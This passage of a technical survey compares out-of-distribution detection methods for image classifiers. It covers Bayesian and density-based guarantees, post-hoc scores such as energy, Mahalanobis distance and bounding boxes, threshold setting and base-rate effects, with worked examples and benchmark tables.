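| MNIST | 0.1 | 9.6 | 97.3 | 99.7 |
| SVHN | 11.9 | 99.6 | 94.0 | 99.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10.9 | 100.0 | 87.6 | 98.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.8 | 99.9 | 84.2 | 90.3 |

The last-layer Bayesian method failed on MNIST, where its average confidence on the noise was 99.9%, although Kristiadi and colleagues write that all the Bayesian methods perform well far from the data. The other three results are excellent, but the test noise was a scaled version of the noise used to choose the prior. The gains on ordinary OOD images were small. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the AUROC rose from 95.8% to 96.4% on house numbers and from 91.9% to 92.7% on scenes.

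Treating the whole network as Bayesian may help more when training data are scarce. Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, trained on 5,000 MNIST digits and used entropy as the score. The AUROC for telling pictures of clothing from digits was 94.2% with the Bayesian network and 79.3% with an ordinary one. When they trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 examples, starting from pretrained weights, and tested on house numbers, the AUROC was 91.1% with the Bayesian network and 90.8% with the ordinary one. They drew 500 sets of weights for each Bayesian score and did not test inputs far from the data.

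### A guarantee from two densities

Meinke and Hein obtain a stronger guarantee by adding a model of where the data are. They fit one density p_in to familiar inputs and another, p_out, to outliers, and mix the classifier's probabilities with equal ones:

p(y | x) = (p_classifier(y | x) × p_in(x) + (λ/K) × p_out(x)) / (p_in(x) + λ × p_out(x)).

Here λ is the assumed ratio of outliers to familiar inputs, which they set to 1. The classifier's answer stays about the same where familiar data are much more likely than outliers, but every class gets a probability of about 1/K where outliers are much more likely.

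Both densities are mixtures of 100 Gaussians, and training keeps every Gaussian in p_out at least twice as wide as the widest in p_in. A wide Gaussian falls off more slowly than a narrow one, so p_out is always larger than p_in far from the data. For example, suppose that familiar inputs and outliers in the plane follow Gaussians with the same centre and standard deviations of 1 and 2 respectively, and that a two-class classifier has confidence 1 everywhere. At the centre, p_in is four times p_out and the mixed confidence is 0.90. The mixed confidence drops to 0.56 at a distance of 3 and to 0.5002 at a distance of 5.

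Meinke and Hein prove that confidence falls below (1 + ε)/K beyond an explicit distance from the training data. This limit comes from the densities, so it holds for any classifier, including ReLU classifiers. Like the RBF theorem, the result holds in every direction, so a threshold above 1/K closes the acceptance region in input space.

They can also bound confidence over a ball around a given input. Around each of 200 noise images per dataset, they computed the largest ball on which their model's confidence was provably at most 1.1/K, then searched these balls for failures of other methods. This search defeated Outlier Exposure every time. Their own model could not fail because its guarantee defined the balls, so the comparison shows that other methods have such failures but is weaker evidence of how the methods rank overall. On ordinary test images, their model performed about as well as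 Outlier Exposure. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, its AUROC was 94.2% on CIFAR-100 and 98.2% on SVHN.

The guarantee is useful only to the extent that the Gaussians fit the training data tightly. Meinke and Hein chose simple Gaussian mixtures because more powerful density models offer no control over the likelihood they assign far from the data, and some assign high likelihood to unfamiliar images.

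### Keeping distant inputs distant

The Gaussian densities use the distance between images in pixel space, which is a poor measure of how similar they are. Distance-aware networks use the distance between learned features instead, and constrain the feature map so that it cannot place an input far from the training data next to a familiar one.

Deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ), which Van Amersfoort and colleagues introduced in 2020, gives each class a centre in feature space. The score for class k is exp(−d_k²/2s²), where d_k is the distance between that centre and the input's features after a learned linear map, and s sets the width. If all the scores are low, the system rejects the input. A training penalty discourages scores that change too quickly or too slowly as the input changes.

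SNGP (spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process), also from 2020, puts a Gaussian process on top of a residual network. Each block of such a network computes h(x) = x + g(x). Spectral normalisation scales down the block's weights to limit how much g can stretch distances. If g multiplies no distance by more than α < 1, then

(1 − α)‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ (1 + α)‖x − x′‖.

The left side prevents the block from merging distant inputs. With L blocks, the lower factor becomes (1 − α)^L. For α = 0.5 and eight blocks, it is 0.0039, so two inputs 1,000 apart remain at least 3.9 apart in feature space. Combined with units whose outputs fade with distance, such a bound would close the acceptance region in input space, which an unconstrained feature map cannot guarantee.

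The proof requires every layer to preserve distances, which practical image networks do not do. A ResNet-18 turns the 3,072 values of a CIFAR image into 512 features, and no continuous map into fewer dimensions can give every input a different output. DUQ's penalty applies only around training examples, so it does not guarantee that distances are preserved elsewhere. SNGP usually approximates its Gaussian process with a fixed number of random cosine features. These features keep the logits bounded but do not fade to zero far from the training data, so the predicted probabilities need not become equal there.

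Two of the experiments above used no distance constraint. Rashid and colleagues fitted DDU to an ordinarily trained network, and it still rejected all the far-away inputs, so distance in feature space can be enough for such tests. DDU's weak benchmark results suggest that ordinary features place many unfamiliar photographs close to familiar ones, a problem the constraint should reduce. Kristiadi and colleagues' Gaussian process did well on distant noise, but with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, its AUROC on house numbers was 63.1%, against 78.8% for the ordinary network.

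Choi and colleagues add that methods based on class centres or densities do not extend naturally to networks that predict numbers.

### Accuracy, data and computation

| Method | Behaviour far from the data | Outliers needed | Main extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier Exposure | Confidence still tends to 1 | Real data | Outliers in each training batch |
| CEDA | Confidence still tends to 1 | Noise | Twice as many training passes |
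| ACET | Confidence still tends to 1 | Noise or real data | About 42 times as many training passes |
| RBF network | Near-equal probabilities, proved | None | One unit per training example |
| PreLoad | Extra class wins on almost every ray, proved | Real data | Outliers in each training batch |
| Bayesian last layer | Limit below 1, proved for two classes | Noise, to set the prior | A short fitting step after training |
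| Two densities | Near-equal probabilities, proved | Real data | Two mixtures of 100 Gaussians |
| DUQ and SNGP | Proved only if features preserve distance | None | Constraint on each training step |

The figure for ACET includes one pass for each real image and 41 for the noise image paired with it (40 to find the worst adjustment and one to train on it).

Most of these methods reduce accuracy only slightly, if at all. In Meinke and Hein's comparison, the test error on CIFAR-10 was 5.6% for the ordinary network, 4.7% for Outlier Exposure, 6.1% for ACET and 5.8% for their own model. On CIFAR-100, the errors were 23.3%, 24.7%, 25.2% and 25.9%, respectively. A network with an extra class also fails to classify any familiar input that it assigns to that class. Kristiadi and colleagues' two-class approximation leaves every predicted label unchanged, because z has the same sign as the original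 logit.

Real outliers are harder to obtain than computing time. Rashid and colleagues used their set of 300,000 images because 80 Million Tiny Images is no longer available. No comparable collection of irrelevant examples exists for medical records or network traffic, so methods that need only noise, or no outliers at all, are more attractive in those fields.

Someone with a trained network has two options that take less computation. Rashid and colleagues fine-tuned ordinary networks with PreLoad for ten passes through the data. The CIFAR-10 network then rejected all the far-away inputs and accepted 12.0% of the benchmark inputs, twice as many as after full training. The Bayesian last layer needs no retraining. On CIFAR-10 it took 23 seconds to fit and lengthened prediction on the test set from 1.2 to 1.7 seconds, while the all-layer version needed 151 seconds.

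## Adding a detector to a classifier that is already trained

Many builders start with a trained network that is impractical to retrain. They can add a post-hoc detector, which leaves the network unchanged. The detector computes a score from the network's logits or internal features and compares it with a threshold. The formula for the score determines the shape of the accepted region.

We can compare the main scores on a small example. Suppose a network's last hidden layer has two features, h₁ and h₂. The training examples of class A have the feature vectors (0, 1), (2, 1), (1, 0.5) and (1, 1.5), with mean (1, 1). The class B vectors form the same pattern around (3, 3). The last layer computes the logits z_A = 4 − h₁ − h₂ and z_B = h₁ + h₂ − 4.

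### Scores that use only the logits

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability, which is the confidence itself. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed replacing it with the energy

E(x) = −ln Σ e^(z_k),

where the sum runs over all K classes. The detector accepts x when −E(x) exceeds a threshold. The value of −E always lies between the largest logit and that logit plus ln K, so it mostly measures how large the largest logit is. Softmax discards this information, because ln(confidence) = E(x) + (largest logit). In one of their examples, a CIFAR-10 classifier gave a familiar image a confidence of 1.0 and a house number 0.99, while −E was 11.19 for the familiar image and 7.11 for the house number.

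Liu and colleagues argue that training lowers the energy of familiar inputs, so an input's energy is a guide to its density. This argument is incomplete because the training loss doesn't determine the energy of any input. Adding the same constant to all of an input's logits changes its energy by that constant but leaves its probabilities and training loss unchanged. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether energy follows density.

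ODIN, the detector of Liang, Li and Srikant, also starts from the softmax. It first changes the input slightly in the direction that raises the network's confidence, then divides the logits by a large temperature T and takes the maximum probability. For large T this probability is approximately

1/K + (largest logit − average logit) / (KT),

so ODIN ranks inputs by how far the winning logit exceeds the average.

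All these scores can accept open regions. In a ReLU network, the gaps between logits grow along almost every ray. Wherever the largest logit also grows, the negative energy −E eventually exceeds its value on every training example, so a distant input can score as more familiar than the training data.

A builder who can do some retraining may use energy as a loss. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 network to keep the energy of familiar images below one margin and the energy of outlier images above another. With outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, the network accepted 3.3% of OOD images at the threshold that accepted 95% of familiar ones, compared with 8.5% for Outlier Exposure. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a comparison on plant disease photographs, sets the two margins from the original network's energies on familiar and OOD validation images.

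### Directions that the last layer ignores

Another weakness of logit scores is that they miss some changes in the features. *FEVER-OOD* (Isaac-Medina, Che and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem for energy. The last layer multiplies m features by a matrix to produce K logits. If m is larger than K, there are at least m − K independent directions in feature space along which no logit changes, so energy and any other score that depends only on the logits stay constant along them too. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 has 512 features and ten classes, so it has at least 502 such directions.

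ReLU features cannot be negative, which limits how far a feature vector can move in some of these directions. But if the last layer had random symmetric weights, it would be practically certain, by Wendel's theorem, that the vector could move without limit in at least one direction.

Isaac-Medina and colleagues reduce the problem by inserting a layer with fewer features and penalising the last layer if it responds too weakly in any remaining direction. On a hundred-class subset of ImageNet, these changes lowered the average FPR95 of an existing energy method from about 40% to 36%. Both require further training.

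### Distances in feature space

A Mahalanobis detector measures distance in units of the spread of the data. The builder computes the mean feature vector μ_k of each class and one covariance matrix Σ of the deviations from those means. A new input with features h then gets the score

M(h) = min over k of (h − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_k).

The detector accepts the input if M(h) is below a threshold, so the accepted region is a union of ellipsoids with the same shape and size, one around each class mean. In the example, Σ is diagonal with entries 0.5 and 0.125, so each ellipse is twice as long in h₁ as in h₂.

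Relative Mahalanobis distance is the distance to a class minus the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all classes together. This subtraction opens the region. The covariance of that Gaussian is Σ plus the covariance of the class means, which has rank at most K − 1, so the two distances cancel in all but K − 1 directions. In the example, the point (43, −7) gets the same relative score as the centre of class B at (3, 3).

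A nearest-neighbour detector stores the feature vectors of the training examples and scores an input by the distance to the k-th nearest one. It assumes no particular shape, and with k = 1 the accepted region is a union of balls around the stored examples. Storing 2,048 single-precision features for each of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images takes about 10 GB, while the means and covariance matrix of a Mahalanobis detector for the same features take about 25 MB. Zhang and colleagues also warn that stored training features expose a system to privacy attacks.

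Nearest-neighbour detectors for images usually divide each feature vector by its length before measuring distances. This makes (3, 3) and (3000, 3000) identical, so the accepted region becomes a set of cones and is open again.

### Boxes around clusters

Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, replace the stored examples with ranges. For a convolutional network, the procedure has four steps:

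1. For each channel of the monitored layers, record the fraction of image positions where it is active and its minimum and maximum value. Add the features of the last hidden layer, and scale everything except the fractions to remove its overall size.
2. Divide the training examples of each class into clusters with similar activation fractions. The number of clusters is the square root of the number of examples, or about 70 for a CIFAR-10 class.
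3. For each cluster, store the smallest and largest value of every recorded quantity. These ranges define a box.
4. For a new input, add up how far its values fall outside each box of the predicted class, and take the smallest total.

A variant of step 4 counts the violated ranges instead of adding up distances. An aggregated version computes the score for every class and averages the scores, using the classifier's probabilities as weights. This helps when the predicted class is uncertain.

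Yahiaoui and colleagues state that for fully connected ReLU networks, the accepted region is bounded in input space if the first layer has full rank. This is because a range for a first-layer unit's weighted sum selects a slab, as described earlier, and n independent slabs enclose a bounded region in n dimensions. The image version monitors only late layers and removes the size of most quantities, so this guarantee does not apply to it.

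### One distant point under each score

The table shows the scores for a familiar input at (3.5, 3.25) and two distant ones at (13, 3) and (13, −7). Each threshold is the strictest that accepts all eight training examples. The nearest-neighbour score compares each training example with the other seven and leaves the feature vectors at their original lengths.

| Score | Accepts if | (3.5, 3.25) | (13, 3) | (13, −7) |
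|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | at least 0.88 | 0.996 | 1 (to 10 decimal places) | 0.98 |
| Energy (−E) | at least 1.12 | 2.75 | 12.0 | 2.02 |
| Mahalanobis distance, squared | at most 2 | 1 | 200 | 800 |
| Nearest neighbour | at most 1.12 | 0.56 | 9 | 13.5 |
| Bounding box, distance | 0 | 0 | 9 | 18.5 |

The softmax and energy scores accept both distant points, (13, 3) and (13, −7), while the distance scores reject them. Softmax and energy even score (13, 3) as more familiar than any training example. The point (13, −7) differs from the centre of class B only in a direction that doesn't affect the last layer's output, so the two have the same logits.

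The distance scores close the region only in feature space, so they still accept a distant input that the network maps to familiar features.

### Clipping large features

*ReAct* (Sun, Guo and Li, 2021) found that OOD images often produce a few unusually large values in the last hidden layer. It replaces each feature h_i with min(h_i, c) before the last layer computes the logits, then calculates energy or another score from those logits. The threshold c is set so that about 90% of the activations on familiar data fall below it. A feature of size 5 with a weight of 2 adds 10 to the logit, but only 2 after clipping at c = 1.

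With an ImageNet ResNet-50 set to accept 95% of familiar images, ReAct lowered the share of OOD images accepted from 58.4% to 31.4% across four OOD datasets. Classification accuracy fell from 75.1% to 73.8%, but a system can avoid this loss by using the unclipped features to choose the label. With the clipping cutoff at the 99th percentile, the share of OOD images accepted was 44.6%. At the 65th percentile it was 74.6%, which is worse than without clipping.

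Clipping caps the ReLU features and therefore the logits, so the score can no longer grow without limit, but clipping does not by itself close the region. With c = 4, the point (13, 3) becomes (4, 3), where −E is 3.0, and the detector still accepts it. Every point directly to its right gets the same score, so it is accepted too.

### Angles and lengths

A detector presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2025 uses a pattern called neural collapse. Late in training, the features of each class gather around their class mean, and the means spread out until they are equally far apart. After subtraction of the overall mean μ, each class mean points in the same direction as the weight vector w_c that the last layer uses for that class. Liu and Qin (2023), in *Detecting Out-of-distribution through the Lens of Neural Collapse*, observed that familiar test images also lie closer to these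 directions than OOD images do, well before the collapse is complete. Their score for an input with predicted class c is

w_c·(h − μ) / ‖h − μ‖ + α × (sum of |h_i|).

The first term depends on the angle between the centred features and w_c, so it accepts features inside what the paper calls "infinite hyper-cones". The second term raises the score of features far from the origin, because OOD features tend to lie nearer to it. α was chosen from four values using images of random noise.

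In the example, with α = 0 and a threshold of 1, this score accepts (13, 3), which scores 1.09, and rejects (13, −7), which scores 0.14. With α = 0.01 and the same threshold, it also accepts points in the direction of (13, −7) once they are about 4.3 times as far from the overall mean as (13, −7) is. The second term grows without limit as the features grow, so the score eventually accepts inputs in every direction in which the features keep growing.

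### Benchmark results for near and far inputs

The table gives AUROC for near OOD inputs, then for far ones, under Zhang and colleagues' protocol. The network is a ResNet-50 for ImageNet-1K and a ResNet-18 for the other datasets. For ImageNet, the near sets contain images from other ImageNet categories and a hand-checked collection, and the far sets contain plants and animals, textures, and varied web photographs. SCALE is a later method that rescales a network's features before computing a logit score. The bounding-box figures are for the aggregated distance version.

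| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 88.0, 90.7 | 80.3, 77.8 | 83.3, 90.1 | 76.0, 85.2 |
| ODIN | 82.9, 88.0 | 79.9, 79.3 | 80.3, 91.7 | 74.8, 89.5 |
| Energy | 87.6, 91.2 | 80.9, 79.8 | 82.5, 90.9 | 75.9, 89.5 |
| SCALE | 84.8, 86.4 | 81.0, 81.4 | 84.8, 94.0 | 81.4, 96.5 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2, 89.7 | 58.7, 69.4 | 61.9, 74.7 | 55.4, 74.3 |
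| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.8, 92.2 | 80.2, 82.9 | 82.6, 88.1 | 77.0, 86.4 |
| Nearest neighbour | 90.6, 93.0 | 80.2, 82.4 | 81.6, 93.2 | 71.1, 90.2 |
| Bounding box | 90.8, 95.1 | 80.3, 87.6 | 84.1, 95.1 | 77.9, 95.1 |

ReAct raised energy's score on ImageNet-1K to 77.4 for near inputs and 93.7 for far ones. On CIFAR-10 it lowered both scores slightly, to 87.1 and 90.4, although Sun and colleagues had reported a small gain there with different OOD data. Averaging Liu and Qin's results in the same way gives their detector 88.8 and 91.3 on CIFAR-10, and 78.7 and 95.5 on ImageNet-1K. It does well on both datasets without leading on either. Choi and colleagues also found that it did slightly worse than the nearest-neighbour score on CIFAR-10, averaging 90.4 against 91.0.

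The far results do not show a general advantage for closed regions. The Mahalanobis score, whose region is closed in feature space, is the worst in the table on three of the four datasets. The relative Mahalanobis score has an open region and does better on all four. The bounding-box score leads on the two CIFAR datasets and ImageNet-200, but SCALE leads on ImageNet-1K.

The choice of layers and the weighting by class probabilities contribute more to the bounding boxes' success than their shape does. When Yahiaoui and colleagues built boxes from the last hidden layer alone, the far score on CIFAR-10 was 92.5, slightly below that of nearest neighbour. Adding two convolutional layers raised it to 94.5. On CIFAR-100, the same change raised the far score from 83.5 to 88.0 but lowered the near score from 79.6 to 77.5, presumably because near inputs share their edges and textures with the familiar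 data. On ImageNet-1K, weighting by class probabilities raised the distance version's far score from 91.2 to 95.1. They compared these settings on the same CIFAR test sets they used for the scores, so the CIFAR results may be a little optimistic.

Published results also disagree for reasons that have little to do with the detectors. Liu and colleagues reported an average FPR95 on CIFAR-10 of 51.0% for softmax and 33.0% for energy. In the OpenOOD results that Liu and Qin reproduce, softmax did better, with 37.2% against 48.2% for energy. The networks and some of the test sets differ. The definition of FPR95 also differs, because Liu and colleagues treat familiar inputs as positive, while Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as positive.

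Liu and Qin's table also gives much lower Mahalanobis scores on CIFAR-10, averaging 60.4 for near inputs and 73.9 for far ones. These averages match Zhang and colleagues' figures for an ensemble variant of the method, so the row is probably mislabelled.

### Why open regions can do well on photographs

Liu and Qin's observation about the origin explains much of this pattern. An unfamiliar photograph usually has pixel values of ordinary size and tends to produce smaller features than a familiar one, much as Kang and colleagues found for shifted images. A detector can reject it by requiring large features, without setting an upper limit on their size. On ImageNet-1K, adding the sum of the features to a nearest-neighbour score raised its average AUROC from 82.4 to 86.4, even though the detector then accepts sufficiently large feature vectors.

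ReAct seems to conflict with this finding, since it treats large features as a sign that an input is OOD. Both can be right if OOD images activate a few features strongly and most weakly. In Liu and Qin's experiments, adding the sum of the features raised the average AUROC on ImageNet-1K from 84.4 to 88.6, but adding only the largest feature made no difference.

Inputs that are far from the training data because of their large magnitude are a different test. Gaussians fitted to the features detected the scaled noise used by Rashid and colleagues, which confidence scores failed to detect. But Yahiaoui and colleagues cite earlier work in which Mahalanobis-style scores failed on simple synthetic images, so a closed region in feature space does not guarantee that a detector will reject images without recognisable content.

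### Changing the network underneath

The ranking can change a lot with the backbone, the network that supplies the features. The next table gives near and far AUROC on ImageNet-1K for a ResNet-50 and two vision transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T. ASH is another method that reshapes features before computing a logit score. The bounding-box figures are for the aggregated count version.

| Score | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-T |
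|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 76.0, 85.2 | 73.5, 86.0 | 76.8, 86.3 |
| ASH | 78.2, 95.7 | 53.2, 51.6 | 46.5, 44.6 |
| Mahalanobis | 55.4, 74.3 | 79.0, 92.6 | 75.2, 91.5 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 77.0, 86.4 | 80.1, 92.6 | 78.3, 92.3 |
| Nearest neighbour | 71.1, 90.2 | 74.1, 90.8 | 71.6, 89.4 |
| Bounding box | 78.6, 95.1 | 82.3, 92.0 | 83.0, 93.0 |

On the transformers, Mahalanobis distance rises from near the bottom of the ranking to near the top, while ASH falls to about the level of guessing. Zhang and colleagues suspect that designers tailored most detectors to convolutional networks. But ASH's poor result may depend on the implementation. Liu and Qin tested it on a ViT-B/16 with the same accuracy and obtained an FPR95 of 11% on the plant and animal photographs, which is far better than guessing under either definition.

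There is less evidence on large pretrained models. Zhang and colleagues compared an ordinary ImageNet classifier with DINOv2 and with CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. All three had the same transformer architecture. DINOv2 had a linear classifier trained on top, while CLIP had no further training and chose the class whose name best matched the image. DINOv2 beat the ordinary classifier on both near and far inputs. CLIP was much better than the ordinary classifier on far inputs but showed no clear advantage on near ones.

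This comparison tested only the maximum softmax probability and the largest logit, so it shows that better features help simple scores, but not whether distance scores gain more or less from them. CLIP compares only the directions of its image and text vectors, so a logit score computed from CLIP accepts cone-shaped regions of feature space.

How a network was trained also affects how well a detector works on it. Training with AugMix, which randomly distorts and blends versions of each image, raised ASH's near score on the ImageNet ResNet-50 from 78.2 to 82.2, a larger gain than many changes of detector bring. A builder who can choose among several trained networks should therefore compare combinations of network and detector.

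In all these results, only ordinary test images count as familiar. When Zhang and colleagues also counted corrupted, restyled and newly collected images of the known classes as familiar, the softmax detector's score on ImageNet-1K fell from 76.0 to 60.8 for near inputs and from 85.2 to 72.3 for far ones. Most other detectors also lost more than ten points on near inputs, because they tended to reject familiar objects in an unfamiliar style.

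## Setting the threshold and testing the rejections

Benchmark rankings of detectors change with the network and the dataset, so a builder has to test the chosen detector on the system's own data. The builder needs normal inputs to set the threshold and several sets of unfamiliar inputs to find out which ones the detector wrongly accepts.

### Fixing the threshold on normal data

To set the threshold, the builder computes unfamiliarity scores for held-out normal inputs, which were not used in training, and sorts the scores. With 999 held-out inputs, setting the threshold at the 950th smallest score accepts 95% of normal inputs, because a new normal input is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking and the detector accepts it in the first 950. This works for any detector if no scores are tied and the new input comes from the same source as the held-out ones. A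 new scanner or a software update can change the source.

Training examples are unsuitable for setting the threshold because they usually get lower scores than new normal inputs. For instance, a nearest-neighbour detector scores an input by its distance to the closest stored example, so every stored example gets a score of zero.

The 95% acceptance rate is an average over possible held-out samples. With 999 held-out inputs, the true rate typically differs from 95% by about 0.7 percentage points, and with 99 inputs by about 2.2. Even when the overall rate is correct, the rate for a single class can be poor. If a classifier has ten equally common classes, the detector could reject 41% of one class and 1% of each of the others and still accept 95% of normal inputs.

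### Tests on inputs that nobody used for tuning

Once the threshold is fixed, the builder can count how many inputs it accepts from each of four test sets:

- near OOD inputs, such as examples of a class withheld from training;
- far OOD inputs;
- scaled inputs, as in Hein and colleagues' test;
- searched inputs, which start as noise or OOD examples and change in small steps that lower the unfamiliarity score.

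The search should target the score that the system compares with its threshold, since an input with high softmax confidence may still fail a distance threshold. The search is worth the extra computation because a detector can reject noise perfectly and still accept slightly adjusted noise, as with CEDA.

The four results should be reported separately. In *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026), a Mahalanobis detector on a teacher network had an average FPR95 of 1.09% on inputs from other domains and 81.21% on unfamiliar classes from the same domain. Averaging the two gives 41%, which is far from both. Small test sets also limit what a good result can prove. If a detector accepts none of 100 OOD inputs, its true acceptance rate could still be as high as 3%.

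Tuning a detector on OOD data can overstate how well it detects unfamiliar inputs. Liang and colleagues chose ODIN's temperature and the size of its input perturbations using OOD samples, and other methods learn a separate set of weights for each OOD dataset. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) attributes an inflated gain in detection to the detector recognizing particular datasets rather than novelty. The paper checks for this by fitting a detector on some OOD datasets and testing it on another that was not used for fitting.

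A familiar class in the OOD test set causes the opposite error. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) reports an AUROC of 32.6%, far worse than guessing, for a detector tested on scanned documents. The test counted memos as OOD even though the training data included them. Removing the memos and retraining raised the AUROC to 91.1%.

Balachandran proposes treating it as a warning sign of this mistake when a linear classifier trained with labels separates the supposed OOD class almost perfectly, but no detector fitted only to familiar data exceeds an AUROC of 65%. In a controlled trial, this pattern appeared in 18 of 20 contaminated settings and 1 of 32 clean ones.

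### Why most rejections can be false alarms

Suppose a system receives 10,000 inputs, of which 100 are OOD. Its threshold accepts 95% of normal inputs and 20% of OOD ones. It therefore rejects 495 of the 9,900 normal inputs and 80 of the 100 OOD inputs. Only 80 of the 575 rejections, or 14%, are correct. In general, the share of rejections that are correct is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f),

where π is the share of inputs that are OOD, d is the share of OOD inputs that the detector rejects, and f is the share of normal inputs that it rejects.

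The share of rejections that are correct depends heavily on π. If only 10 of the 10,000 inputs were OOD, 1.6% of rejections would be correct. On a benchmark with equal numbers of normal and OOD inputs, 94% of the same detector's rejections would be correct. The detector is still useful at π = 1%, because only 0.2% of the inputs the classifier labels are then OOD, compared with 1% without the detector.

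A tighter region accepts fewer OOD inputs but rejects more normal ones. The table assumes that the scores of normal and OOD inputs follow two bell curves of equal width, spaced to match the example at 95%. This gives an AUROC of about 96%.

| Normal inputs accepted | False alarms | OOD inputs rejected | OOD inputs missed | Correct share of rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 990 | 89 | 11 | 8% |
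| 95% | 495 | 80 | 20 | 14% |
| 99% | 99 | 56 | 44 | 36% |
| 99.9% | 10 | 27 | 73 | 73% |

Tightening the region from 99% to 95% catches 24 more OOD inputs and adds 396 false alarms, or about 17 for each extra catch. The change is worthwhile only if missing an OOD input does more than about 17 times as much harm as a false alarm. Tightening it further to 90% adds more than 50 false alarms for each extra catch. The customary 95% is a convention for comparing detectors, and a builder who knows how harmful each kind of error is and roughly how often OOD inputs occur can choose a better threshold.

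### Unfamiliar classes inside the region

No threshold can help if an unfamiliar class lies where the normal data are densest. Suppose class B again follows a circular Gaussian around (3, 3) with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the detector accepts a disc of radius 1.22, which holds 95% of B. If an unfamiliar class C has the same centre but a standard deviation of 0.1, the detector accepts practically all of it. Since C's members are usually closer to the centre than B's, the AUROC is about 4%. To reject half of C, the builder would have to shrink the disc to a radius of 0.12, which would also reject 97% of B.

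The disc in this example is closed and fits class B as well as possible. Separating C from B would require another measurement on which the two classes differ.

The problem also occurs in a less extreme form with photographs. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) collected unfamiliar images from ImageNet's own validation set. An earlier project had relabelled the set's 50,000 images and left 2,597 without a class. Annotators checked these and kept 655 that clearly showed something outside the thousand classes. One showed a Denison barb, a small fish, but was labelled "electric ray".

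Rozumnyi and colleagues tested 21 post-hoc detectors on each of eight networks trained or fine-tuned to classify ImageNet. At the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, the best combination of these networks and detectors accepted 64.4% of the unfamiliar ones. It used DINOv3, a large pretrained vision model, with a variant of relative Mahalanobis distance. The best detector for an ordinary ResNet-50 accepted 80.2%. They also tested models trained on images and text, and every combination in the study accepted at least 51% of the unfamiliar images.

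These images are harder than most because people had mistaken them for members of a known class. If all the OOD inputs in the base-rate example were this hard, even the best of the 21 detectors would catch only 36 of them, and 7% of its rejections would be correct.

"Normal" held-out data can also contain OOD inputs, which make up at least 1.3% of it in this dataset. If a detector gave all of these the highest scores, they would account for part of the 5% it rejects, so the threshold would be looser than intended.

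### The argument that detectors answer the wrong question

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that such failures follow from how these detectors work. Training a classifier requires it to learn what distinguishes its own classes from each other, but not what distinguishes them from anything else. Feature scores therefore measure whether an input's features are unusual, and logit scores measure whether the classifier's prediction is uncertain. An input from a different distribution can have ordinary features and still receive a confident prediction.

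A ResNet-18 trained on the airplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10 classified these three classes with 95% accuracy, but its features for dogs almost entirely overlapped its features for cats. A Mahalanobis detector separated dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of only 53.7%.

They then estimated how much of the error on ImageNet no detector could avoid. For each network, they trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and OOD images, although a detector would not have the OOD images in advance. They call the remaining error "irreducible". On ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs from other categories, it was still above 5% for the largest DINOv2 model. "Irreducible" is too strong a word, because a curved boundary or features from an earlier layer might separate some of the remaining images.

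Much of the remaining gap came from irrelevant features. When Li and colleagues used OOD data to select the most useful directions in feature space, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC rose by more than ten points on average. But in a vision transformer, the directions that helped on ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on textures and on plants and animals, so a builder who doesn't know what the OOD inputs will look like can't tell which directions to keep.

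Photographs that contain several familiar objects give a classifier good reason to be unsure, and logit scores also separated these photographs poorly from ImageNet-OOD, with an AUROC of only about 60%. At the usual threshold, 14 networks using logit scores accepted more than 60% of OOD images on average. In a language test, a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another accepted more than 95% of inputs from a second dataset, SNLI. This is weaker evidence because SNLI has the same task and the same three labels, so the model may be right to accept its inputs.

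Common remedies did not remove these faults. In one experiment, a network learned to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of a reject class. It rejected bottles and cans but often failed to reject hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. A Bayesian last layer became worse at detecting OOD inputs as the training set grew, because more data reduced the uncertainty about the weights without making OOD inputs any less likely.

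Li and colleagues also object to detectors based on the density p(x) of familiar data. By Bayes' rule, the odds that x is OOD depend on the ratio p(x | OOD) / p(x), and p(x) alone does not determine this ratio. In their example, familiar inputs follow a bell curve around 0 and OOD inputs follow one around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The true density ranks inputs by their distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of 85.5%. A wrong density centred far to the left in effect ranks them from left to right, which gives a higher AUROC of 92.1%.

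This example undermines density estimates, but it equally supports closed regions. If the OOD inputs were centred on −2 instead, the true density would still give an AUROC of 85.5%, but the wrong model's would fall to 7.9%. Thresholding the wrong model produces a halfspace, which does better than the closed interval around 0 only if the builder correctly guesses which side the OOD inputs will come from. The closed interval is safer when the builder doesn't know the side.

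The argument is strongest for unfamiliar classes that resemble known ones and weaker for inputs far from the data, which feature distances can detect well. Balachandran responds that the two papers' findings complement each other. In 19 uncontaminated settings, a linear classifier trained with labelled OOD examples reached an AUROC between 87% and 100%, and no detector without such examples matched it. The information needed to recognise the OOD inputs was therefore often present, but the detectors could not learn how to use it from familiar data alone.

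### What familiar data alone can teach

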